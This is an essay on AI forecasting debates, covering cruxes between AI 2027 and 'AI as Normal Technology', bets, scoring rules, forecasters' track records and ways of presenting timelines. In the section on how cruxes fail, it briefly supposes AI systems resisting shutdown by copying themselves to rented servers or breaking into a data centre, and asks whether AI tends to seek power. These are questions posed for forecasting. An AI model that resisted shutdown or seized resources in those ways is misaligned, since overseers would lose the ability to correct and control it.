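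The two sides have argued about it in public several times. Kokotajlo's side replied at length to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One dispute is about how fast people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that hospitals and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people, because mistakes are costly. The reply cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it.

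Both can be right, since one side describes institutions and the other individuals. A crux would need a measure that both accept, and the obvious candidate is how much of people's work involves AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Their opponents expect the hours to rise quickly but deny that hours measure importance, because an official could get an entire tariff policy from one chatbot session.

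Another dispute could produce a better crux. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to learn high-stakes skills slowly, as it did with driving, which took over two decades, because it has to practise in the real world, where errors do harm. AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how much data today's systems need, and that could change. An AI system that mastered an unfamiliar practical job after a few weeks of practice would support the reply. If systems kept needing years of practice even as they improved at everything else, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

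In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, spent two days at a workshop with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which both sides revised and published in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

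The statement lists 11 points of agreement. Both sides thought that AI might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and that in 2029 it might still fail at chores such as booking a flight to Paris. They also thought that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each later than in April. The common ground may now be smaller, given the 2027 forecast that Lifland and his colleagues made a year later.

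The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens when AI systems do AI research. Kokotajlo's side expects rapid self-improvement to follow, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world data and experience to hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement, so they accept it as a crux. Both sides also agree that if strong AGI came into use within a decade, the world would not be normal at all.

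This crux is a poor early warning. If Kokotajlo is right, the evidence that convinces Narayanan will not arrive until the fastest changes are about to begin or have already begun. The authors were therefore working together on measurements that might distinguish the two futures earlier.

Narayanan may have named an earlier test himself. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that Narayanan said in an interview he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Someone would still have to decide what "fairly general-purpose" means and how often the assistant may fail.

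Some organisers look for something other than a crux. Boeree's *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* is a debate in which the two men also had to make the best case for each other's views and criticise their own. This should help people who misunderstand each other, but the institute's participants mostly understood each other already and still disagreed. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tries to shift the argument from forecasts to strategy. The joint statement did some of this too. It records agreement, for example, that companies should be open about their safety measures and that governments should watch for rapid AI progress taking place in secret.

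### Putting money on it

To make a bet, two people have to agree on a question, a deadline and a judge. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to make resources scarce, bet the economist Julian Simon that the price of $1,000 worth of five metals would rise faster than inflation over ten years. The price fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576. But metal prices swing widely, and Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods, so the result was weak evidence about who was right about scarcity.

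Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so in 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. This resembles a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed the money elsewhere at 2%, he would have owed $129, so the bet was a good deal only if he thought the chance of extinction by 2030 was at least 35%. But he also joked that he wanted to take advantage of Caplan's habit of winning bets, so the terms may be weak evidence of what he believed.

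A forecaster who expects AI to make everyone rich has a milder version of the same problem, because money will be worth least to her if she wins. An earlier step is easier to bet on. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on ten tasks that include writing prize-worthy books and long, error-free programs. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. If he cared only about the money, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident of winning to take the bet.

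A crux makes a good bet when two people disagree about its odds. The median sceptic gave the METR question a 1% chance of resolving yes, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Suppose the sceptic agrees to pay $90 if it resolves yes, and the concerned participant agrees to pay $10 if it resolves no. The sceptic expects to gain $9 by his estimate, and the concerned participant expects to gain $15 by hers. But if both people give the same odds, neither has a reason to bet. Kapoor and Larsen couldn't find a strong disagreement about the next few years, so they would have had very little to bet on.

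### How cruxes fail

Questions are often worded too vaguely, so people who imagine different events may think they have agreed on a crux when they haven't. One concerned participant said his answer to a question about resisting shutdown varied enormously with what counted as resisting. An AI system would be hard to switch off if it had copied itself to several rented servers or broken into a guarded data centre, but the second would be far more alarming.

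Exact wording can cause the opposite problem. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power and resist shutdown whatever their goals are. The organisers asked instead whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would show such behaviour by 2030. That question was easier to settle, but neither group's median member would have changed their estimate, partly because some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

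Both sides also need to trust whoever decides the answer. In the question about a theoretical solution to AI safety, the concerned group was to choose the panel of experts, so a sceptic who doubted those experts had no reason to be persuaded by their verdict.

People may also disagree about what "if" means. If a government passes strict rules on AI, the rules might reduce the danger, but their passage might also mean that something frightening had led the government to act. A forecaster should ask how worried the sceptic would be, all things considered, in a world where the rules exist, because that is the situation they will both be in if the rules pass.

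Even a clear answer may come too late or address too small a part of the problem. The best answers available by 2030 would leave most of the disagreement about 2100 unresolved. A good forecasting record over a few years may not help much either, particularly when the two sides' records are similar, as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found for superforecasters and experts overall. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to make near-term questions more useful by asking experts to link them in a simple network, where the chance of each answer depends on earlier ones. Readers can then see what a series of surprises would imply.

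Finally, people can reinterpret the answer once they know it, and the problem can begin before the event. A sceptic who is asked what he would think if METR found dangerous abilities may picture a result that only technically counts, because he doesn't expect anything worse. One sceptic said the abilities might exist in a "Yes, but only barely" form. If the finding is dramatic, he should raise his forecast more than he said he would. If it is weak, the concerned participants have reason to raise theirs less. Both sides can avoid much of this argument by describing a weak yes and a strong yes in advance and stating the probability they would forecast after each.

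Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI might soon beat the best humans on most existing tests, but said beforehand that these tests are poor measures of ability to do a real job. They set a good example by objecting early, because readers can then ask them what a better test would be.

It isn't yet clear whether people who name a crux change their minds as they said they would. Most of the questions from the 2023 project won't have answers until 2030, and the researchers will have to wait until then to compare the 22 participants' predicted changes of mind with their actual ones.

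## How forecasters and sceptics have fared against events

Events have already settled many shorter-range forecasts about AI, and both sides made some bad ones.

### How to score a forecast

If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, she hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since one in ten such events should happen. To judge her, we need many of her forecasts and a rule that rewards honest probabilities. The usual rule is the Brier score, which counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts the probability she gave, and squares the result. A score of 0 is perfect, and someone who always says 50% always gets 0.25.

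If the true chance of an event is q and she says p, her average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is her own error, which is zero only if she forecasts q. The second is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. If q is 10%, luck adds 0.09 to the expected score. A forecaster who says 30% adds another 0.04, while one who says 3% adds only 0.005, so the second is better. But if the event happens, as it will one time in ten, the better forecaster scores 0.94 and the worse one 0.49. It would take about 85 independent questions like this before the average difference between them was twice its typical chance error.

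We can also compare two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to something that later happened. In 2022, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both thought an AI system was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so a reader who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. That is modest evidence for such a celebrated prediction.

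Recent contest results fit the view that AI has roughly caught up with good human forecasters, though headlines about such results rarely allow for luck. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time in September 2026. Three months later, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, too large a gap to attribute to luck.

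Predictions without probabilities are harder to judge. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That record is poor if the predictions were safe and excellent if they were bold, and we can't tell which from the count.

### What the sceptics missed

The 2022 tournament included questions about the near future as well as human extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

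| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold level at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, the superforecasters gave these four results a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. For each result, the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters' measures how strongly it favours the experts' view of AI. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because the results weren't independent. Language models improved faster than either group expected, and that one surprise could account for all four results, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to 3 than to 65.

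The institute's newer expert panel also expected too little progress. In late 2025 the panel's median forecast was that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that this part of the test had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five, which is a real gain but a smaller one than the percentages suggest.

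In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for the task. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. AI had already made most of the gain the experts expected for the year, with over seven months left.

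Mathematics may have produced a bigger surprise. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance to AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these problems carries a $1 million prize. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, in a form that a computer can check line by line. The prize rules require at least two years of scrutiny after publication, so there is no official verdict yet. If the proof stands, the experts were right that this would probably happen by 2040, but wrong if they expected a long wait. A 60% chance over 15 years works out to about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year.

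Few individual critics attach dates to their predictions, which makes their failures harder to find. Gary Marcus did in August 2024, when he wrote that the generative AI bubble would collapse within days or weeks. In early 2023, just after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on at least five out of six of them by 2029. Within a few months, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. One exam didn't settle the bet, but Caplan wrote that GPT-4 was the real thing after decades of false alarms from AI enthusiasts.

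Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a testable claim in a January 2022 interview. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Later language models easily answered questions about situations like this.

### What the forecasters missed

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* included many numerical predictions so that people could check it. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on those numbers had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on a well-known test of fixing real software would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. AI also sped up research less than predicted, while OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted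 $18 billion.

The overall grade depends on how one combines the predictions. The authors averaged them by category, because seven of the 15 were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. An error in one of the original graphs causes another ambiguity. The length of programming tasks AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace shown by a curve from the authors' actual model. They published both figures, though readers who had seen only the graph had seen the wrong curve.

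By then they had also moved their dates about four years later. Their December 2025 model put automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. After METR's report from inside Anthropic came out in November 2026, the dates moved earlier again. Zvi quotes Lifland as saying that his own median for an AI able to take over AI research went from about 2030 to 2027. If METR was right, AI was now speeding up research five months ahead of the original scenario. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to progress accelerating as it did, so this forecast was also wrong, this time because it expected slower progress.

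New evidence should move a forecast, so changing dates this often doesn't justify a sceptic in saying that forecasters know nothing. A forecaster whose dates always moved in the same direction would be easier to fault, because he could have predicted the next change. The swings do show how uncertain the dates are. Anyone who reorganised their life around 2027, then around 2034 and then around 2027 again was treating a median as a firm date, when it means the forecaster sees about an even chance of a later one.

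Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on his 2021 forecast of the years to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that one could mistake it for a garbled but basically reasonable history. That is impressive, but people remember this forecast because it did well and have forgotten many failed ones. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his skill because it became famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

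Other short-range predictions did worse. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, it was writing far less than that across the software industry. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, has a mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track and four as open or too early to judge. One prediction, that openly available models would fade, clearly failed.

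Between 2025 and 2026, forecasters at Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also pushed back their date for a "weakly general" AI system. In July 2026 their forecast was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, pass a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and succeed at an old Atari game. The date can therefore slip because AI is progressing slowly or because nobody has tested a single system on all four.

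Enthusiasts can underestimate AI as well. At the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey asking them to forecast AI developments in 2025. Most had heard about it through an AI newsletter or its social media posts, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

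| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

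OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, around the time the survey opened, so some starting points were already out of date. The revenue figure was old too, but Epoch AI estimated that a current one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue. She noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite mistakes, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

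### What still supports doubt

AI may do well in tests and still save people little time. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. They took 19% longer when they could use it, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small, the programmers knew their projects unusually well, and the tools have improved a great deal since. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

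Anthropic's evidence included informal polls of its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the company's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and based its main finding on test scores, which had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a statistical margin of 1.5 to 2.8.

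Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further reasons for caution that METR itself gave. The scores come from tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on real work. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR found no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident. Anthropic's redactions also keep outsiders from checking much of this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement from co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

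A sceptic can accept the 1.9-fold speedup and still doubt what it implies. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR found that fully autonomous contributions were not yet driving the work. Nearly doubling the speed of work with humans in charge is consistent with Kokotajlo's feedback loop, but also with a loop that dies out, as Erdil expects.

Slow adoption gives sceptics another argument. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, blames the "enormous inertia" of the real world for delaying full social change, in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Alexander largely agrees. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will then take less than ten more years to actually do half of them. Together, the two medians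 put the second milestone around 2044. He points out that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them.

Slow adoption counts against some forecasts, but not against *AI 2027*, which correctly predicted that the AI assistants of 2025 would struggle to find widespread use. Revenue growth counts against the view that AI will spread slowly, because by Epoch AI's figures customers were paying AI companies nearly five times as much at the end of 2025 as a year earlier.

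### How much a good record is worth

The tournament's AI experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but its climate experts did worse than them on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters. Perhaps specialists are generally too optimistic about their own subject, and AI was an exception.

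Across all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the rule that continues the trend.

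This should bother the sceptics who told Field that extrapolating from a graph is naive, because their own judgement might have done worse. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander adds that people who extrapolate from graphs had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, which now looks about right. However, the rules had an advantage in the tournament because many questions were about things that change slowly or events that were unlikely to happen, so "more of the same" was usually a good answer. The rules may also fail over thirty years even if they work over three.

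The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of the risk of several catastrophes by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. So a superforecaster's record doesn't support his low estimate, nor does the olympiad result support a worried expert's higher one. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as people who expected them later.

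Two people can agree on how AI will score on tests next year and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example. Both might expect AI to do very well on programming tests, but Erdil thinks we can learn less from such results about how close we are to automating the economy.

Forecasting records also build up unevenly, because someone who gives an event a low probability gains little credit when it doesn't happen. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Sceptics can therefore be right for years without gaining much credit, and can lose it after a single surprise. The scoring should work this way, but it means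 that a decade without surprises would be weaker evidence about who was right than either side might expect.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions in ForecastBench, a test that compares AI and human forecasters, have answers so far, and most of those had the shortest deadlines. Almost every record in this debate has the same limitation, and nobody has a long series of settled forecasts about events decades ahead.

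### Whether events moved people

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the answer was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022, a shift of only two years over six years of argument and steady progress. It moved 12 years earlier, to 2047, in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and then to 2042 in December 2024.

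The surveys can't isolate the effect of events, though, because arguments about AI also became much more prominent in 2023 and different people answered each time. About 10% of those invited to the latest survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The dates for all tasks and all occupations have both moved earlier, but they are still inconsistent. The date for all occupations fell from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and then to 2098, which is still 56 years after the date for all tasks.

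The institute's panel offers a cleaner comparison because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Even in an eventful year, 74% of all participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point.

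In 2022, superforecasters were much more doubtful about AI than the experts, and months of argument barely moved them. In the spring 2026 survey, they expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did (2047 against 2050), and AI that can reliably do eight-hour programming tasks two years earlier (2028 against 2030). The survey's participants and questions differed from the tournament's, so this doesn't prove that events persuaded the superforecasters, but it is what we would expect if they had.

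In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), he says they are now close. He had also doubted that the models could produce new insights, until they began to solve open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has some stake in the answer, but the contest results support him.

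Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published an essay in 2022 about the nonsense GPT-3 produced in reply to absurd questions. A year later he said in an interview that progress in AI was making some of his core beliefs collapse, and that it terrified him. 一色, the editor who explained the revised dates, admits thinking when ChatGPT came out that people were making too much fuss about it, and recognising only later that it was a turning point.

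METR's report on Anthropic shifted the views of people who already followed the subject closely. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% in 2026. Zvi was puzzled that anyone needed the report, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same thing. But a company that wants to sell shares might say so whether or not it was true. METR had less reason to exaggerate and had seen internal data, so its finding was stronger evidence than the companies' own claims, even if it reached the same conclusion.

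### Changing the test after the result

When an AI system passes a test, sceptics often reply that the test never measured intelligence. Forecasters call this moving the goalposts, which is sometimes fair, but sometimes the test really was a poor measure of intelligence.

Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. It was fair for him to change his criterion, because Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that he was wrong to link chess with general intelligence, and he admitted that he had believed in the link.

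An imaginary sceptic lowers his credence in AGI by 2050 from 20% to 10% because AI keeps failing olympiad problems. When AI reaches gold-medal standard, he says that the olympiad is only pattern matching and stays at 10%. But if olympiad results aren't evidence about AGI, the earlier failures shouldn't have counted either, and he should go back to 20%.

Forecasters also sometimes reinterpret their predictions after the fact. When people pointed out that AI wasn't writing 90% of code, Amodei replied in October 2025 that his March prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That claim is much narrower than the one most listeners had heard, and outsiders can't easily check it. He could have said that the broad prediction had failed before making the narrower claim.

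*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on a software benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. A forecaster might blame the benchmark for the low scores. Epoch AI doubted this explanation because other analyses had found errors in only 5–10% of the problems. In February 2026, however, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, just below the forecast, so faulty tests can't explain most of the miss. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up, so anyone who uses the audit to excuse low scores has to discount high ones as well.

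Survey questions can be faulty too. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 to its panel and asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each as the best match for events. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected to this, and also complained that even the "slow" scenario was extremely aggressive. The first objection is clearly right. If every panellist is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", the average answer is 25%, but nobody has given any scenario a 25% chance. The mistake needed correcting whichever side the numbers favoured, and the institute did correct its report, as readers' comments under its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledge.

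The term AGI has caused more trouble than any single test. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, told the Guardian that the term made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, but means less now that existing systems are fairly general. Playtech reports that in the October 2026 poll, 22% of researchers said AGI already existed, while 52% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Both groups could be judging the same systems by different definitions. A sceptic who says "that isn't AGI" may be using a stricter definition or may be evading the evidence. Forecasters can find out by asking him, before the next result, what he would accept as AGI. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* lists in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts, and sceptics can do the same.

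## How to present a forecast to readers who will not be persuaded

Before asking a sceptic what he would accept as AGI, a forecaster should decide what counts as AGI in her own forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to rope together inside the cloud, although none of them will be able to say at which step they entered it. Similarly, the term "AGI" becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and Ord thinks people can already argue about whether today's systems qualify.

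The choice of milestone can move a date by years. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave a median of 2032 for AI that could take over a company's coding and 2035 for AI better than top experts at practically every mental task. He gave 2036 for superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the typical one. He has since moved his dates earlier. Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. His first two were three years apart, although he expected the step between them to take about 15 months. The gap is wider because a small chance of very long delays pushes the later median back.

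The forecaster should also keep the date apart from her claims about impact and danger.

### A range instead of a year

In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all mental tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance that it would happen even later. Ord points out that if Kokotajlo had summed this up as "four years", almost everyone would have heard "three to five years". Ord suspects that a politician who understood the whole distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen. Ord thinks that conclusion undersells the forecast but is still a better summary than "four years".

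He also divided Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. Officials can plan with these figures even if they don't understand medians.

A forecast with a wide range can seem impossible to prove wrong. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred, and a sceptic may fairly ask what could count against it. The forecaster can answer by adding near-term probabilities. Ord gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. If a sceptic says one in 50, its arrival in that time would favour Ord's forecast by ten to one, and its absence would favour the sceptic's by about 1.2 to one.

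A forecaster should also say how much of the forecast is guesswork, because a probability alone doesn't show this. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six, and from the visible sides you might guess one in three.

Lohn suggests asking experts to split their confidence about an AI catastrophe into evidence for it, evidence against it and ignorance, with the three adding up to one. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, which has the same one-to-three balance. A sceptic could see from the split how far the forecaster is likely to change her estimate when new evidence arrives, and forecasters could split their confidence about dates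 the same way. But anyone deciding whether to pay for a precaution still needs a single probability, and experts may find their ignorance harder to measure than the risk.

In a longer text, a forecaster can mark where the forecast becomes mostly guesswork. AI Futures Project's *About Us* does this for *AI 2027* when it describes a role-playing exercise. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the story because that was the last point at which the scenario felt anywhere close to a robust prediction.

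### Bounding a date without pinpointing it

A forecaster can also use a model that she doesn't literally believe. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI system as large as the human brain by trial and error on the hardest tasks people do. Cotra then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and company spending to estimate when someone could afford the training. Her central date was in the 2050s.

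Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms of Cotra's model. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI this way, or that computing power was the only serious obstacle. He also didn't think the model could pinpoint the most likely year, because it left out factors that were almost certain to matter. A climate model, by contrast, combines all the main influences on temperature into a best guess.

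Karnofsky used Cotra's figures to set bounds. On those figures, by 2060 companies could afford almost any training run that anyone thought necessary, and researchers would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. On most subjects he would take "mildly surprised" to mean a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought the claim carried some burden of proof. He also said which other answers he could sympathise with.

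| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Answers he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

A sceptic who says 30% by 2060 can see from this table that Karnofsky considers that estimate reasonable, which the 50% alone wouldn't show. The ranges are still a matter of judgement. Karnofsky kept the probability for 2036 at or below 50% because every argument he had heard for so early a date needed several uncertain things to go right. A reader replied that the case against 2036 did too. Karnofsky asked why the same reply wouldn't have justified predicting, in 1970 or 1990, that transformative AI would arrive within 15 years.

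Cotra's central date now looks too late. She moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the 2050s no longer seem plausible, although most of her disputed assumptions turned out well. According to a passage from Alexander's review, quoted by a reader under AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027*, her forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close. Her big mistake was on algorithmic efficiency, which rose by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she expected. Over five years, that is a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one.

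Alexander's verdict fits people who follow AI forecasting closely better than it fits experts in general, since the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still said 2050. Nobody can score Karnofsky's bounds yet, but he said he would struggle to understand anyone who gave more than 50% by 2036, and serious forecasters such as Kokotajlo now do. His bounds described what was reasonable on the evidence of 2021, so anyone who publishes bounds should date and revise them.

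### A number, a model or a story

A bare number, such as a date, is easy to score later but also easy to misquote. A model takes longer to explain, but it lets critics find out which assumption drives the result, which they can't do with a bare date. Peter Johnson, who examined the timelines model published with *AI 2027*, complained that one of its curves rose so steeply that the starting point hardly mattered. Even "a sloth with an abacus", he said, would reach AGI within a few years. The forecasters admitted that they had built this part quickly and that it didn't work for arbitrary starting points, but they still thought the steep curve was a real possibility.

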